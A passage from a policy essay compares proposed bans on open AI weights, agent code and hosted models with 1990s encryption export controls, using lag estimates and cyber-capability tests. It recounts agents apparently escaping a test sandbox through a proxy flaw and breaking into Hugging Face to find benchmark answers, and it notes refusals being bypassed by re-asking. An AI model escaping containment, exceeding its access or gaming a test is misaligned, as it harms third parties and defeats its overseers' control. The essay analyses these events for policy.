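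This expense gives a government some influence that it never had over PGP, which ran on computers people already owned. But most users of open models don't buy the hardware. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed the company's computers within three days, and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Companies that host open models charge their customers very little. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that an attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. The cost of hardware therefore limits who can run a large model in private, but does little to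 stop people from using one through a hosting company.

#### Why agent code is most like PGP

One programmer can write an agent program, and anyone can copy it in seconds, print it in a book or retype it. A ban on agent code would face almost every difficulty the government had in restricting PGP, including the free-speech claims.

The Apache web server is an even closer match for agent code, because the NSA objected only to the hooks where a user could attach encryption. An agent program likewise has a place to attach a model but doesn't contain one. A rule that restricted programs because of what users might attach to them could cover a lot of ordinary software.

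Agent code is still worth a government's attention, because it affects what a model can do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes two tests by security companies. Semgrep tested how well AI systems found a common flaw that lets users open other people's records, with a score that combined real flaws found and false alarms raised. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and two versions of Anthropic's coding agent scored 37 and 28, while a system Semgrep had built for the task scored between 53 and 61. In Graphistry's set of 59 hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 28, and Anthropic's Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's agent software. Both companies had a product to promote, and the comparisons changed both the model and the software around it, so they can't show how much each contributed. They suggest that good agent code can matter as much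 as a somewhat better model.

But agent code is also the easiest part to replace. Today's models write code well, so a user who couldn't download an agent program could ask a model to write one. In the 1990s, a determined user who wanted encryption software had to find a cryptographer or a book.

#### Why hosted models are least like it

A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can read requests, refuse some, ban a customer or shut down the whole service, as Anthropic did in one evening in June. None of this was possible with PGP. The nearest equivalent to a hosted model in the 1990s was the National Research Council's proposal that telephone companies, rather than callers, encrypt mobile calls. In both cases a company provides the service and can obey the law on its customers' behalf.

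Controls on hosted models therefore fail if someone steals the weights or if customers find a good enough substitute, not because users copy the model. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June order ended because it was difficult to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. Anthropic's new safeguards and its promises to the government are at least as good an explanation, since officials linked them to the decision.

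### How much delay one country could impose

The National Research Council found that the encryption controls had delayed ordinary use abroad, but nobody could measure the delay. With AI, the delay can be roughly limited to the time foreign open models take to catch up. If the American government stops a laboratory from publishing a model or serving it to foreigners, people abroad have to wait only until a foreign laboratory publishes an equally good one.

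Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first public closed model that had scored as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index to calculate an average lag for 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private. For cybersecurity, AISI tested models itself, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index.

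| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

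Raschka's two figures describe the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag grew by a day each day until then. Raschka counted only models the public could use, and laboratories may have had equally good ones in private for longer.

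Developers can tune a model to the questions in public tests more easily than to those in private ones, so open models may be further behind on unfamiliar work than their public scores imply. This is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag.

The measured lag in cybersecurity also depends on the test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI found that the lag had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, but that may not mean the lag has widened again, because the two used different tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's figure. GLM-5.3, the successor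 to GLM-5.2, scored 160, between OpenAI's models of March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

On these figures, a ban on publishing American weights would often not have delayed foreigners at all. The best American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index, against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, foreigners could have downloaded Kimi instead. A ban would have an effect only when an American company was about to publish a model that no foreign open model could match, and then it might delay foreigners by about three months in general ability, or six or seven in cybersecurity.

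The maximum delay could change. If Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models' answers and train on American chips, restricting both might put them further behind. China might also stop its own companies from publishing, as its draft export rules would allow. But a foreign closed model or a theft could end the delay early.

In the 1990s, most of the delay in using good encryption came after it was available, because people abroad kept using whatever their office software had switched on. AI customers seem to change products more readily. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Programmers who use OpenRouter are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching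 easy. But when software reaches a model over the internet, switching can take little more than changing the address it connects to, whereas most volunteers who tried to learn PGP failed.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of three to seven months would have been worth little to the police in the 1990s, who would only have gained some extra time with readable wiretaps. Encryption can hide a crime, but it mainly protects the person who uses it and doesn't itself harm others. A model that is good at hacking can harm people who have never used it, and many of them could repair their systems in a few months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

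A test on the Firefox browser shows what they would be preparing for. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the new code before the update reaches everyone's computer. An attacker who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026), GLM 5.3 did this in a controlled test for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. One result was a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and GLM 5.3 is available to anyone. Firefox's developers could respond by shipping fixes faster, and several months' warning would help them do so.

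The delay helps only if defenders have the better model in the meantime. Suppose a company needs four months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, and open models will match the new model in six months. If the company gets the model on the first day, it finishes two months before open models catch up. If a government review keeps the model from the company for three months, it finishes a month after they do. The June order worked badly by this measure, because Anthropic had to turn Fable 5 off for American defenders as well as for foreigners.

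Some people doubt that the harm is large enough to justify even a well-designed delay. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thought it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that this prediction was failing. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He thought publishing Mythos in April would have been bad, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

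Then came "Black October", a run of serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might have been the wrong word for what was coming. His original argument had two weaknesses. A month is not long, since victims can take longer than that to notice a break-in, and Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 five points below the first version of Mythos. But October's events don't clearly refute him. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws with models from OpenAI and Google, not open ones, and had reported the flaws so that developers could fix them, which is what defenders are supposed to do with the time they have.

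### A ban passed after an outbreak

If AI agents started copying themselves from one company's computers to another's and using stolen passwords to rent more computing power, a frightened Congress might, within weeks, ban the publication of powerful model weights and general-purpose agent code. Something like this agent behavior has happened on a smaller scale, and it is a useful test of what such a ban would achieve.

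#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. They began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the platform's software to run code on one of its machines. They then stole credentials and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters report that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, though OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies.

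When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacking agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. To measure the most they could do, it had trained them to refuse less and had left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The test computers had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's preliminary findings, they then broke into Hugging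 Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the problems.

#### Whether the ban would reach the cause

A ban on open weights and published agent code would not have prevented this. Neither of OpenAI's models was open-weight, and the company could have written any agent code it needed. Requiring export licences would not have helped, since OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. Even a compulsory review before release would have missed the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release.

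The measures OpenAI announced afterwards addressed the cause much more directly. It tightened the controls on its research computers, accepting that this would slow its work, and promised stronger monitoring and protection during internal tests. A law aimed at the same problem would set standards for how laboratories isolate and monitor the agents they test.

Congress would not have known this in the first week. Legislators acting between 16 and 21 July would have had two theories, both wrong, and the open-weight theory would have appealed to them because published models are easy to ban.

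#### Whom it would bind

The ban would apply to American companies, universities and hobbyists who publish models and code, and perhaps to the platforms that distribute them. It would not remove copies people already had or stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing another model. An earlier article in Just Security made a similar criticism of export controls on open models. It argued that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy the openness that made the models useful, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The point about domestic misuse is relevant to the events of July, when the agents came from an American laboratory.

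#### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. They first sent it to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Running it themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

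A restriction meant for adversaries had left honest users with a worse tool, as had happened with the weak encryption that American vendors sold at home. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warned defenders not to assume that their tools would work on real attack material.

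A ban could make an exception for defenders, or laboratories could give them hosted models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the break-in. But a company has to get approval before it is attacked, and small companies are the least likely to have applied. A company using a hosted model also has to send its logs to the laboratory, which in July could have meant Hugging Face sending the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

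#### When the weights are already public

Supporters of a ban could reply that the next outbreak may be different. OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it, but nobody could have done that if the agents had been running on published weights. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and run it where nobody can monitor it. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. If a laboratory were about to publish a model that could spread by itself, stopping the release would be very valuable, even if it gained only six months.

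This is a good argument for testing models before publication, but a ban passed after the outbreak comes too late for the model that caused it. At that stage the size of the weights matters more, because agents carrying a trillion-parameter model would have to move 500 gigabytes to each new location and find several AI chips there. They would have trouble hiding on home computers and could run most easily on rented machines in large data centres. An emergency order requiring cloud companies to look for such agents and shut them down could reach them whether the weights came from California or Beijing, at least where the companies cooperated. Agents using smaller models could hide in more places, though they would probably be less capable. Banning the publication of agent code would help least, because the agents would already have copies and could write more.
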